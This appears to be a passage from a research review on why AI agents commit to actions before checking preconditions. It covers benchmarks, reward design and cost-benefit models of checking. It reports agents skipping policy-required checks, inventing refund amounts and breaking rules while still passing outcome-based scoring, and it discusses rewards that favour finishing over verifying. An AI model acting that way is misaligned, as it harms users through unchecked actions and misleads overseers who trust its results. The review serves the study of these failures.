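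### Reminders that work too well

If models only need to activate what they know, a reminder should help. Li and colleagues tried four general instructions on ten models. The changes are in percentage points.

| Instruction | Original version | Removed version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | +1.2 | −47.5 |
| List the preconditions | +4.3 | −42.3 |
| Break the goal into parts | +3.4 | −45.8 |
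| Imagine that the key resource is missing | +2.0 | −43.6 |

With these instructions, the models mentioned the prerequisite in 84–96% of their answers, and they tended to follow it whether or not it applied. In the car wash example, a model would tell someone buying a gift card to bring the car.

The results were similar with reasoning switched on. Four models kept most of their accuracy on the original version, but none scored above 22% on the removed version. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens hardly changed the results.

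General reminders may well make models apply constraints too widely, but these numbers don't reliably show how much. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons and ignores any limit, so the reasoning test should not have changed its accuracy. But its accuracy on the removed version fell from 76% to between 17% and 20%, so something else must have differed between the tests. It fell by a similar amount under the step-by-step instruction, so the same problem may affect the prompting results. The published figures for the reasoning test even include an accuracy below zero.

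This mistake would also matter less for an agent than for a model answering a two-way question. An agent that looks up a museum the user doesn't plan to visit wastes one call, whereas a model that answers "drive" when there is no need to drive gets the question wrong.

### When a model needs a tool

The Berlin agent's choice was whether to look something up or go ahead without looking. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied a simple version of that choice. They gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems and a calculator. A strong model can multiply two numbers that a weaker one gets wrong, so the researchers defined the need for a tool separately for each model. Each model first tried every problem $x$ ten times without the calculator, and

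$$n(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if all ten answers are correct,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model needs the calculator when $n(x)$ is 1. This definition is strict, since a model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing help. The researchers then offered the calculator and recorded whether the model used it. The first three columns are shares of all problems.

| Model | Needed it, didn't call | Called, didn't need it | Total mismatch | Share of needed calls skipped |
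|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 75% |

Three of the four models skipped the calculator in most cases where they needed it. On 817 factual questions with a search tool, the total mismatch was 30.8–41.8%.

Cheng and colleagues trained two probes on the model's activations to find out where the errors arose. One predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other predicted whether the model would call it. They treated the first probe's prediction as the model's recognition of its need. In most of the mismatches they traced, that prediction was correct and the model did the opposite. This happened even when the probe was very confident, so borderline cases don't explain it.

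The researchers then used the probe to control tool calls, forcing a call when it indicated a need and blocking the call otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The improvement on factual questions was smaller but still substantial. The activations therefore contain information that would lead to better decisions than the models make by themselves.

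It is less clear that the models recognize when they need a tool. Long sums are harder than short ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting length. The probes did worse on factual questions, where the wording reveals less about the difficulty. When the researchers asked the models directly whether they needed a tool, the answers in arithmetic correlated with the real need at only 0.07 to 0.23, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to all 817 factual questions. The models then usually acted in line with their answers. By that measure, these models misjudge their needs and act accordingly, which is almost the reverse of what SafeActBench found.

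The two probes also relied on nearly unrelated patterns in the final layer, both in the small models and in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Cheng and colleagues see this as the point where recognition and action diverge. But probes trained on labels that disagree so often would probably rely on different patterns anyway, so this finding adds little evidence beyond the mismatch itself. The researchers could make models call or skip the tool by altering the activations linked to the call. They couldn't run an equivalent test for recognition, and acknowledge that this part of their evidence is only correlational.

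### Walking into a known wall

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, put GPT-OSS-20B in a small maze where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent saw the whole map before every move, so it never had to look anything up. The researchers picked out 13 decisions, most of them mistakes, and separately asked the model about its surroundings at each one. In three of these decisions the agent had walked into a wall, and each time the model correctly answered that the way was blocked.

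Three chosen examples can't show how often this happens, and a direct question may lead the model to work out something it hadn't considered when it moved. The researchers therefore also measured a gap across 3,194 decisions. A probe estimated from the activations which situations $s$ the agent might think it was in, giving a probability distribution $q$. From the agent's choices, they estimated the value $v$ it seemed to place on each situation. If $T(s,a)$ is the situation that follows move $a$, the belief-action gap is

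$$R(a) = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[v(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[v(T(s,a))\big].$$

The gap is zero when the agent makes the best move according to its estimated beliefs and values. It averaged 0.467 when the agent had to move immediately and 0.268 after the agent had reasoned in writing. Meanwhile, the probe's accuracy at locating the agent fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Reasoning seems to have improved the agent's use of its information without making it any clearer about where it was. However, the estimated values were rough. They predicted only 29.2% of the immediate moves and 45.2% of the later ones, and guessing among four directions would get 25% right.

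The agent rarely corrected a factual mistake when it changed its preferred move. Okcu and colleagues recorded 682 such changes during the agent's reasoning, and the correctness of its answers about its surroundings changed in only 14 of them.

The researchers tried to change the agent's choice in two ways. When they inserted a sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent usually switched. Even when it had been at least 95% sure of its eventual move, it switched in 62.5% of cases. They also edited activations from which a probe could predict how firmly the agent had decided. Pushing these activations toward a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random edit of the same size. Information that a probe can easily read may therefore have little influence on what the agent does, at least through edits of this kind.

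*When Agents Commit Too Soon* gives another reason for caution about internal signals. Llama-3.1-70B researched 100 questions ten times each. When its activations at the fourth step were similar across runs, the runs also tended to have similar lengths, which suggests that the agent had settled on an approach. But runs that had found the same documents had both similar activations and similar lengths, and this accounted for much of the link. Runs that ended in confidently wrong answers looked about as settled as those that ended in correct ones. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its runs more alike than a neutral instruction of the same length did, but no more accurate. A monitor based on this signal might detect that the Berlin agent had settled on a plan, but not whether it had checked conditions first.

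### The right diagnosis and the wrong order

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, gave agents a longer job in which mistakes cost money. Each agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Port congestion, a failing supplier or a rise in demand shows up only through unreliable signs, such as longer waits for ships. The agent places an order every week and has to write its reasons in the same call, so the researchers can compare an action with what the agent said at that moment instead of relying on its answer to a separate question.

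They also wrote a reference program that receives exactly the same signs as the agent and calculates the probability of each hidden problem. A skill score of 1 means the agent did as well as this program, 0 means it did no better than a simple reordering rule that ignores the signs, and a negative score means it did worse than that rule.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 all identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Their skill scores nevertheless ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. Two of the four did worse than the simple rule, and these two were slightly faster at identifying problems.

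In scenarios with long-lasting problems, the importer ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks that the agents had diagnosed correctly. The weeks bad enough to notice were also the hardest to handle, so these shortages may not reflect a failure to act. The two lowest-scoring agents ran out least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly. They appear to have spent too much on protection, for example by flying goods in at $15 a unit when sea freight cost $4. The equivalent for the Berlin agent would be to buy a second, refundable trip after learning that the museum might close.

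Deb and Krishnan disclose that the reference program has an advantage over the agents. It has the exact probabilities that each problem will start and continue, whereas the agents get only a description in words. An agent that correctly reports congestion at the port may still lack the information to estimate how long it will last. Part of the apparent failure to act on knowledge is therefore due to missing information.

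### Knowing the facts and choosing the next step

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), by the same researchers as the car wash variations, tested 18 systems in 19,663 situations from household games, customer service, web navigation and similar tasks. In each situation, a system chose the next action from a list and separately answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked. All the systems except GPT-6.1 choose without writing out any reasoning. The table shows three of the systems. JEV is a commercial model built to make such choices quickly.

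| System | Wrong action, all facts right | Wrong action, some fact wrong | Share of errors made with all facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 10.5% | 29.9% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 17.2% | 32.2% | 80.9% |
| JEV | 20.8% | 38.1% | 73.1% |

Li and colleagues emphasize the last column and conclude from it that most wrong actions follow a correct reading. The column is less striking than it looks, because GPT-6.1 got every fact right in 94.3% of the situations, and most of its errors were bound to fall among them. Correct reading helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee the right action. GPT-6.1 was almost three times as likely to choose badly when it had misread a fact.

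A wrong action after correct answers may also mean that the researchers asked about the wrong facts. They state a condition for ruling this out. Take a set $S$ of situations in which all the factual questions have the same answers, and let $G(s)$ be the set of right actions in situation $s$. The facts are enough to choose by only if

$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset,$$

so that at least one action is right in all of these situations. If no such action exists, a system could answer every question correctly and still have no way to tell what to do.

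The researchers then generated situations that meet the condition. Some systems could read every fact from the record, and could choose perfectly when given only the facts. When they had to do both, their accuracy dropped by 20 to 45 points. Giving them their own factual answers recovered 15 to 28 points. A short program that applied those answers chose correctly at least 96% of the time, so the answers contained enough information. This is the clearest evidence for a knowing-doing gap in any of these studies.

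In situations from the ordinary tasks, by contrast, supplying the correct facts added at most 7 points for all but two systems. In the household game ALFWorld, no set of facts raised JEV's score by more than 5 points, but telling it the next sub-goal added 16. JEV often lacked that sub-goal. The Berlin agent may have had the same problem, because "find out whether the museum is open" is a sub-goal, and an agent can have extensive knowledge of museums without adopting it.

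### Two meanings of knowing

The evidence supports this explanation best when "knowing" means answering a question correctly. Models that can judge a proposed action or read the relevant facts often fail to act accordingly, and the generated situations show that this can happen even when nothing the model needs is missing. As with the first explanation, though, a correct answer doesn't show that the model had the fact in mind when it acted.

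The claim about internal knowledge is weaker. The calculator experiment shows that activations can contain information that would improve a model's decisions. But nobody has shown that this information was available to the rest of the model as knowledge and that something then blocked it. The patching experiment came closest, and it worked in one of two models by bringing in the constraint from another prompt. The models in the most detailed experiments had between 3 and 20 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The leading commercial models are closed to outside researchers, so these results may not carry over to them.

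A knowing-doing gap fits cases of premature commitment best when the decisive fact is already in the agent's transcript, as it may have been for the flight with too few tickets in DeepPlanning and the missing records in SafeActBench.

When the Berlin agent paid, it had only general knowledge about closures and probably didn't know the dates for March 2027, so it needed to use what it knew to prompt a search for them. Here the second explanation is close to the weaker version of the first, because in both the agent could have thought of the closure but didn't. Neither explains why the agent booked next instead of checking, which may depend on what its training rewarded.

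## Third explanation: agents are trained and scored to finish

According to the third explanation, the Berlin agent books before checking because its training rewarded finished bookings, whether or not it checked first. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on how an attempt ends, an agent that skips the check and gets lucky earns the same reward as one that checks and then books.

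### What the reward covers

The simplest rewards depend only on the result. *VerlTool* (2025), a framework for training agents that use tools, describes the typical reward as 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. For agents that change records, a program can compare the records at the end of the run with what they should contain. *StateForge* (2026) does this, giving credit for each required change and deducting points for unintended ones. It doesn't require a particular sequence of calls, which makes sense because most tasks have several valid solutions. But looking up the museum's opening dates changes no record, so the agent gets no credit for the lookup itself.

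*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) points out that a reward of this kind gives feedback only at the last step, however long the task. Some rewards also discourage extra calls. EnvFactory, a system cited in *StateForge*, includes a penalty for length. But it also compares the agent's calls with a reference sequence, which would favor a lookup if the reference contained one.

A badly designed reward can miss the failure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, discusses an agent that fills in web forms. If the scoring program checks only that the agent submitted a form, the agent learns to submit forms instead of doing what the user asked. A reward for confirmed reservations would miss the Berlin agent's mistake in the same way.

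Even a well-designed reward can go out of date. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a reward based on saved web pages may credit an answer that was right when the pages were saved but is wrong now. An agent trained this way would not be penalized for relying on last year's opening dates.

Some training also scores the steps along the way. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes such rewards for search agents. One system, StepSearch, rewards each search for the new information it finds and penalizes redundant searches. The companies behind the leading commercial models disclose little about their rewards, so outsiders can't tell how strongly those rewards favor finishing.

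### When skipping a check pays

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how a reward could discourage checking. Suppose that venues are closed in a share $c = 1\%$ of training episodes, and that an extra call derails the run in a share $d = 2\%$ of cases, for example because the agent misreads the page or runs out of steps. Suppose also that nothing else goes wrong, and that an agent that finds a closure earns full marks for offering an alternative. Then

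$$P(\text{success without a check}) = 1 - c = 99\%, \qquad P(\text{success with a check}) = 1 - d = 98\%.$$

Training would favor skipping the check when venues are rarely closed. But if they were closed in 10% of episodes, skipping would succeed only 90% of the time and checking still 98%, so training would favor checking. The result also depends on what earns the reward.

| Venues closed | What earns the reward | Without a check | With a check |
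|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A visit to an open venue, or an alternative if it is closed | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | A visit to an open venue, or an alternative if it is closed | 90% | 98% |
| 10% | Only a visit to an open venue | 90% | 88.2% |
| 10% | Any confirmed booking | 100% | 88.2% |

In the last two rows, an agent that finds the venue closed and stops gets no credit. An agent that checks therefore succeeds only if the venue is open and the extra call goes well, which has probability $(1-c)(1-d)$. This is lower than the success rate without a check, no matter how common closures are.

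The 2% risk is probably too high for a strong current agent. In DeepPlanning, GPT-5.2 made about 224 calls per trip. If each call had carried an independent 2% risk of ruining the plan, only about 1% of its plans would have been fully correct, but 35% were. The risk per call must therefore have been below about 0.5%. With a risk that low, checking would raise the expected reward even if the chance of closure were 1%, unless the reward also penalized extra calls. With a penalty of $\ell$ per call, checking raises the expected reward only if $c > d + \ell$.

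A one-point difference is also a weak signal. It takes about 2,300 runs of each kind to reliably distinguish a 98% success rate from a 99% one. Training can involve many more runs than that, but a small difference may do little to change a habit the model already has.

### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about questions of fact. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores higher than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero. The researchers reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that models optimized for such tests learn to guess.

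They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

The same penalty would change the booking calculation. If an agent lost nine points for booking a closed venue and scored zero for a derailed run, it would average $0.99 - 0.01 \times 9 = 0.90$ points by skipping the check and 0.98 by checking. Training would then favor checking even though only 1% of venues were closed.

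But the comparison with guessing is imperfect. A model that answers "I don't know" can't earn the point, while an agent that checks whether the museum is open can still make the booking and earn full marks. The pressure against checking is therefore weaker than the pressure against admitting ignorance, except where the scorer gives no credit for stopping because the museum is closed. Kalai and colleagues also give a theoretical argument and a review of tests, but they didn't train models under different scoring rules.

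### Successes that hide a skipped check

Lin and colleagues emphasize that a correct result doesn't show that an agent established the facts before acting. Researchers have measured how often agents skip this step in versions of τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent must follow a written policy, and the standard score depends mainly on the final state of the company's database.

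In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) looked for runs in which the agent skipped a check the policy required but still reached the right result. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and mentions making it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancel without looking up the booking date, and because the customer is telling the truth, the database still ends up correct.

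To find such cases automatically, the researchers had a language model turn the airline's policy into short programs that each check whether a particular action is allowed. They then ran these programs on every action that changed the database. When a program needed a fact, such as the booking date, they searched earlier in the trajectory for a call that had returned it. If there was none, the agent had acted without the fact.

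Six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times. Among the runs in which the agent changed the database, 8–17% ended correctly despite a missing check. GPT-5-chat had the highest rate, 17.3%. The check that agents skipped most often was whether a flight was still available before they moved a customer onto it, which is close to the failure in the Berlin run. The researchers had added a flight-status tool for this check, but a flight search that listed available flights also counted.

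*PolicyGuide* (2026) applies the same idea to individual actions. In successful runs by an ordinary agent, 25.4% of the database changes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the shop tasks lacked at least one required lookup. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in *Near-Miss*, which counts runs.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use a broader measure they call "corrupt success". They had GPT-5 review the successful runs of three models for six kinds of violation. It found at least one violation in about 27% of its own successes and in as many as 78% of Mistral-Large-3's. The researchers checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94–95% of them.

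Skipped checks account for a minority of these violations, which also include misquoting the airline's policy and inventing refund amounts. Actions that broke the policy made up 24–35% of the violations in the airline tasks, depending on the model, and some of those actions would have been wrong even if the agent had checked first.

The study does show how ordinary scores can mislead developers. In the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%. After the researchers disqualified runs with violations, the rates were 16% and 27%. A developer who chose between these models by the ordinary score would pick the one that breaks more rules, and the same could happen with two versions of one model. Scoring can therefore favor careless agents even if it plays no part in their training. None of these studies shows that outcome scores made the agents careless,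 since a model that already skipped checks would produce the same results.

### Agents that should hold back

If training rewards finishing, agents should find it harder to hold back than to act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the request, the tools or the data. The agent should complete one task, but decline or ask a question in the other. A pair counts only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero.

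The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have held back. Seven models canceled a flight before noticing that the user's instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. In tasks where the problem became apparent only during the run, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent, so more checks would not have prevented those failures.

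The agents were also about as likely to hold back correctly when the task involved changing something (58.5%) as when it only involved providing information (61.8%), although a careful person would be more cautious before canceling a flight than before writing a summary.

The 21-point gap fits the third explanation but doesn't establish it, because noticing a hidden contradiction may be harder than following a clear instruction. Current training also doesn't always produce agents that are too ready to act. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better when it should have held back (79.0%) than when it should have acted (76.5%).

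Liu and colleagues found that newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting than earlier ones but worse at holding back, which suggests that finishing and holding back are not parts of one general ability. Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at holding back, but the study included only two Gemini models, a small one and a later, larger one, so size may explain Gemini's improvement.

#### Acting too soon in a car

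*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests assistants that control a simulated car. Its 240 tasks include 50 ambiguous requests, which the agent should resolve by looking something up or, if that fails, by asking the driver. GPT-5 handled 68% of these correctly at least once in three attempts but only 36% all three times, so it could often do the right thing but not reliably.

The researchers also examined why GPT-5 kept failing certain tasks. Acting too soon accounted for about 80% of these failures on ordinary requests and 90% on ambiguous ones. For example, GPT-5 sometimes opened the sunroof without first making the weather check its instructions required. The category also includes failures other than skipped checks, such as choosing the fastest route without offering the driver the alternatives.

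Kirmayr and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that rewards plausible completion, including training on the preferences of human raters, who may not notice when a model leaves something out. They didn't test this directly, but one comparison is relevant. The model xLAM-2-32B, which its developers had trained on examples from τ-bench, did about as well on ordinary requests as the larger GPT-OSS-120B (38% and 39%). It scored 12% against the larger model's 24% on ambiguous requests, and 24% against 45% when the car lacked a tool or information the task needed. Training on completed tasks seems to have taught it little about when to stop. But the two models differ in size and design, and the researchers didn't test xLAM's original version, so they can't say whether the extra training made it worse at handling these requests.

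#### Forecasting the unpredictable

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) had agents play an analyst. A client asked each agent whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, and the agent could give a forecast, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Such short-term movements are close to a coin flip, so searching could not have helped and declining was the right choice.

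Twelve models gave a forecast in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of real market indicators. A separate experiment suggests that the professional appearance of the data mattered more than whether it was true. The models gave a forecast in 24.5% of cases with a sparse panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data, and 36.8% with a full panel of invented figures.

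Results varied widely between models. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect of the full panel, while four other models never gave a forecast and three nearly always did. Most forecasts were also cautious. With the full panel of genuine indicators, only 7.5% of answers gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. Telling a client that a price has a 55% chance of rising is a much smaller mistake than buying a non-refundable ticket.

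When Aggarwal told the models to classify the question before acting, they called it unpredictable about 90% of the time and then almost never gave a forecast. Without that instruction, they often gave one. A habit of answering that training rewarded could explain this, but the knowing-doing gap could explain it equally well.

### Changing the reward

A direct test would train two copies of the same agent on the same tasks, reward only one for checking that preconditions hold, and count how often each looks up information before a consequential action. Few such tests exist, and the closest experiments mostly measure something else.

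Rewarding an agent just for making tool calls is risky. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for success or −1 for failure, then adds 0.1 points for each turn with a valid call. It caps this bonus at one point because a model might otherwise repeat pointless calls, but an agent that opened the same page ten times could still collect the full bonus.

Other developers reward useful steps. For *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a small model, they scored each turn on its accuracy and the information it added, and combined these scores with an outcome reward. The model made fewer recurring errors and completed more tasks. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent was more accurate when trained with rewards for individual steps than with outcome rewards alone. Both results suggest that the choice of reward affects how agents work, but greater accuracy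 doesn't show that an agent checks more before acting.

*VeriCUA* (2026) rewards checking explicitly. It trains a judge to decide whether an agent operating a computer has completed its task. The judge can give its verdict immediately or first have a separate program inspect the computer. A reward for correct verdicts alone would treat a lucky guess and a verified answer the same, so the researchers made the reward depend on whether the judge had inspected anything. According to the third explanation, agents' training also fails to distinguish luck from checking. But the judge doesn't have to complete a task such as a booking, so the result may not carry over to agents.

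There is also evidence that outcome rewards can teach some checking. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whether a solution was correct and rewarded them only for the final verdict. The models also became better at finding the first faulty step. On records of agents' work, three models improved by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, a smaller and less consistent gain than in mathematics. The researchers explain that a mathematical error usually appears in a particular line, whereas an agent may fail because of something it never did. Skipping a check is a failure of this kind, so outcome rewards may be especially poor at correcting it.

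Two further experiments changed the training examples instead of the reward. Aggarwal trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers, that showed when to answer and when to decline. The model then gave no forecasts on the original 40 share-price questions, but this restraint often disappeared when the prompt left it no room to reason before answering. In the other experiment, Singh and colleagues' small model coped better with changed conditions after practicing on tasks in which conditions had changed. This training resembles raising the closure rate in the booking calculation, and the result is consistent with the third explanation. But the researchers measured completed tasks, so the model may have become better at recovering from surprises without checking for them more often.

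### Failures without agent training

The main objection to the third explanation is that models overlook preconditions even without training as agents. The models that recommended walking to the car wash were answering an ordinary question, with no tools to call and no task to complete. GPT-4o, the oldest commercial model in *AgentAbstain*, also had the lowest rate of correctly holding back among the 17 models. Even for tasks it could complete, it held back in only 40.9% of the matching versions where it should have. If training agents to finish tasks had created the problem, a model that predates most of that training should have done better than its successors.

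One reply draws on Kalai and colleagues, who argue that false answers first arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and survive later training because tests reward guessing. Premature commitment could have a similar history. The model may learn the habit from travel accounts that seldom mention checking opening dates, and later training may do little to correct it because unchecked bookings usually succeed. The reward would then explain why the failure persists but not how it began.

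A defender of this explanation could argue that chatbots also learned to finish, because human raters preferred complete and confident answers. This might account for GPT-4o and the car wash, but it makes the explanation harder to refute, since nearly every widely used model has had some training of this kind. Comparing the same model before and after agent training would be more informative. If the model checked less often afterward, the training would have made the problem worse, whereas no change would mean only that the training had failed to correct it.

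The explanation also has to account for agents that stop too early. In SafeActBench, agents often gave up before finishing an investigation that should have ended in no action. Rewarding completed bookings wouldn't teach an agent to give up early, but penalizing long runs might.

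## Fourth explanation: skipping a check is sometimes reasonable

According to the fourth explanation, many of the failures that researchers report are defensible because an agent can't check everything before it acts. Before paying for the hotel in Berlin, an agent could look up the museum's opening dates, the weather forecast, planned rail strikes and the hotel's recent reviews, but if it looked up everything that might matter, it would never book anything. In some of the reported failures, the request was unclear and the agent chose an ordinary reading of it. In others, the agent saved effort by skipping a check that would almost certainly have found nothing.

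### Ten thousand people at the car wash

Many people blamed the car wash question itself for the models' wrong answers. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes one social media comment calling it a "Stupid and unclear example." The question doesn't mention where the car is, so a reader could assume it is already at the car wash. On this view, "walk" is a reasonable answer.

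If so, people should often give the same answer. Wunderlich had the company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". That beat most of the models, but more than a quarter still chose "walk".

With 10,000 answers, sampling error is less than one percentage point. The bigger problem is that Wunderlich reports nothing about who the participants were or whether they were paying attention, and describes them as having "no time to think". Suppose a fifth of them pressed a button at random. Half of those would have hit "drive" by luck, so the share among everyone else would be

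$$\frac{0.715 - 0.2 \times 0.5}{0.8} \approx 77\%.$$

The models also had to write a reason for their answer, while the participants apparently only had two buttons.

Wunderlich compares the human result with GPT-5, which chose "drive" in seven of ten runs. But GPT-5 changed its answer from run to run, whereas the human figure could come from 7,150 people who would always choose "drive" and 2,850 who never would. A mistake also isn't reasonable just because many people make it in a hurry. The human baseline shows that the question is easy to get wrong, but not that it is ambiguous.

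### What speakers take for granted

A better argument for the agents comes from linguistics. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) draws on presupposition theory, which studies what speakers take for granted. Someone who says "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that exactly one reservation matches that description. Listeners usually accept such assumptions without comment, "provided that nobody objects", as the philosopher David Lewis put it.

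A short question gives the listener little context, so the listener tends to interpret it in the usual way. People who ask whether to walk or drive 50 meters usually just want to get themselves there, and walking is good advice. The user in Cologne likewise assumes that the Pergamonmuseum is open, and a polite listener wouldn't normally question that.

If the model answered wrongly because the prompt didn't say where the car was, adding the location should fix the answers. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never chose "drive" when it received the question alone. It chose it 30% of the time when the prompt included a profile with the car's model, location and parking status, and 85% of the time when it instead had to set out the situation and the task before answering. With 20 answers per condition, these percentages are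 rough, but the difference between 6 and 17 correct answers is unlikely to be chance. For this model, at least, the unclear location was a minor part of the problem.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the ambiguity altogether. They wrote 1,145 requests that can't succeed, such as refueling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes. They screened out any request containing a separate task that a model could sensibly complete while ignoring the problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go ahead in 54.8% of cases.

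That score is harsh, because a model also failed if it pointed out the problem and then did the calculation anyway, which some users might want. But Claude completed 31.1% of the tasks without raising the problem. The researchers selected requests that had already fooled a strong model, so these rates don't measure how often such mistakes happen in everyday use. Still, models overlooked obstacles even when no ordinary reading of the request would make the task possible.

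An agent can also look up an assumption before acting on it, which a listener in conversation often can't do. Zhao and colleagues treat a tool result as a possible objection in Lewis's sense. They propose that an agent look up whatever a read-only call can settle and ask the user about the rest, unless it can act first and disclose the doubt while the action can still be undone. Their standard applies however unlikely the problem is. A defender of the fourth explanation would reply that the decision to check should depend on how likely a problem is and how much effort the check takes.

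### When a check is worth its cost

*ToolGate* takes its rule from Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information: *ToolGate* (2026) has an agent seek evidence only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. For a booking, let $p$ be the chance that the condition has changed, $d$ the chance that a check reveals the change, $L$ the loss that the user avoids by learning of it, and $c$ the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, the user bears the cost of the check plus the loss from changes it misses, $c + p(1-d)L$. Checking is better when

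$$pL > c + p(1-d)L, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad p\,d\,L > c.$$

The cases below use invented values, with $d = 0.9$ and $c = €0.10$.

| Booking | $p$ | $L$ | $p\,d\,L$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable hotel | 3% | €400 | €10.80 | Check |
| Refundable booking | 3% | €5 | €0.135 | Barely worth checking |
| Non-refundable hotel, remote possibility | 0.01% | €400 | €0.036 | Skip |

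The last row shows why an agent can't check everything. If 50 such remote possibilities each needed their own lookup, the agent would spend €5.00 to save an expected €1.80.

A lookup probably costs less than ten cents. In *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 answered 500 questions and searched the web for 32% of them. This cost at most $5.80, or less than four cents per search, not counting the time a user spends waiting.

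A check can also do harm by raising a false alarm. An agent booking a trip to the Panorama building might read the closure notice for the main museum and call off a perfectly good weekend. If $f$ is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and $F$ is what it costs, the condition becomes

$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,F.$$

With $f = 1\%$ and $F = €20$, false alarms add about €0.19 to the cost of each check. Checking is still easily worthwhile for the non-refundable hotel, but no longer for the refundable booking.

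Wu, Lee and colleagues found that unnecessary searches can make a model's output worse. They had GPT-OSS-120B describe people, places and other subjects with and without a web search. Searching improved 44% of the descriptions that were poor or middling without it, but made 32% of the good ones worse. A museum's official page should mislead an agent less often than a page of mixed search results, so $f$ is probably much lower for the Berlin check.

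Some of the skipped checks that SafeActBench counts as failures may be reasonable by this standard. An agent that makes five of six required lookups fails, even if the sixth had almost no chance of changing the decision. Lin and colleagues didn't estimate the effort each lookup takes, so we can't tell how many early actions would meet the standard. The agents that acted after failing to obtain a decisive record would be hard to excuse, though, because the result of that lookup determined whether they should act.

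#### Paying to keep the choice open

An agent booking a room in December cannot find out that a pipe will burst in February. If the room is refundable, the user can still cancel when that happens. Economists call the benefit of being able to change a decision as information arrives "quasi-option value", a term that *Metis AI* (2026) traces to a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher.

Let $q$ be the chance that the museum closes after the booking, $e$ the chance that the user learns of it before free cancellation ends, and $R$ the loss on a refundable room. The refundable rate is then worth an extra price of up to

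$$q\,e\,(L - R).$$

With $q = 2\%$, $e = 0.9$, $L = €400$ and $R = €5$, that comes to €7.11. But if nobody checks again before the cancellation deadline, $e$ is close to zero and the user has paid extra for almost nothing. A refundable booking therefore lets the check happen later, but it still has to happen before the deadline.

### When to ask the user

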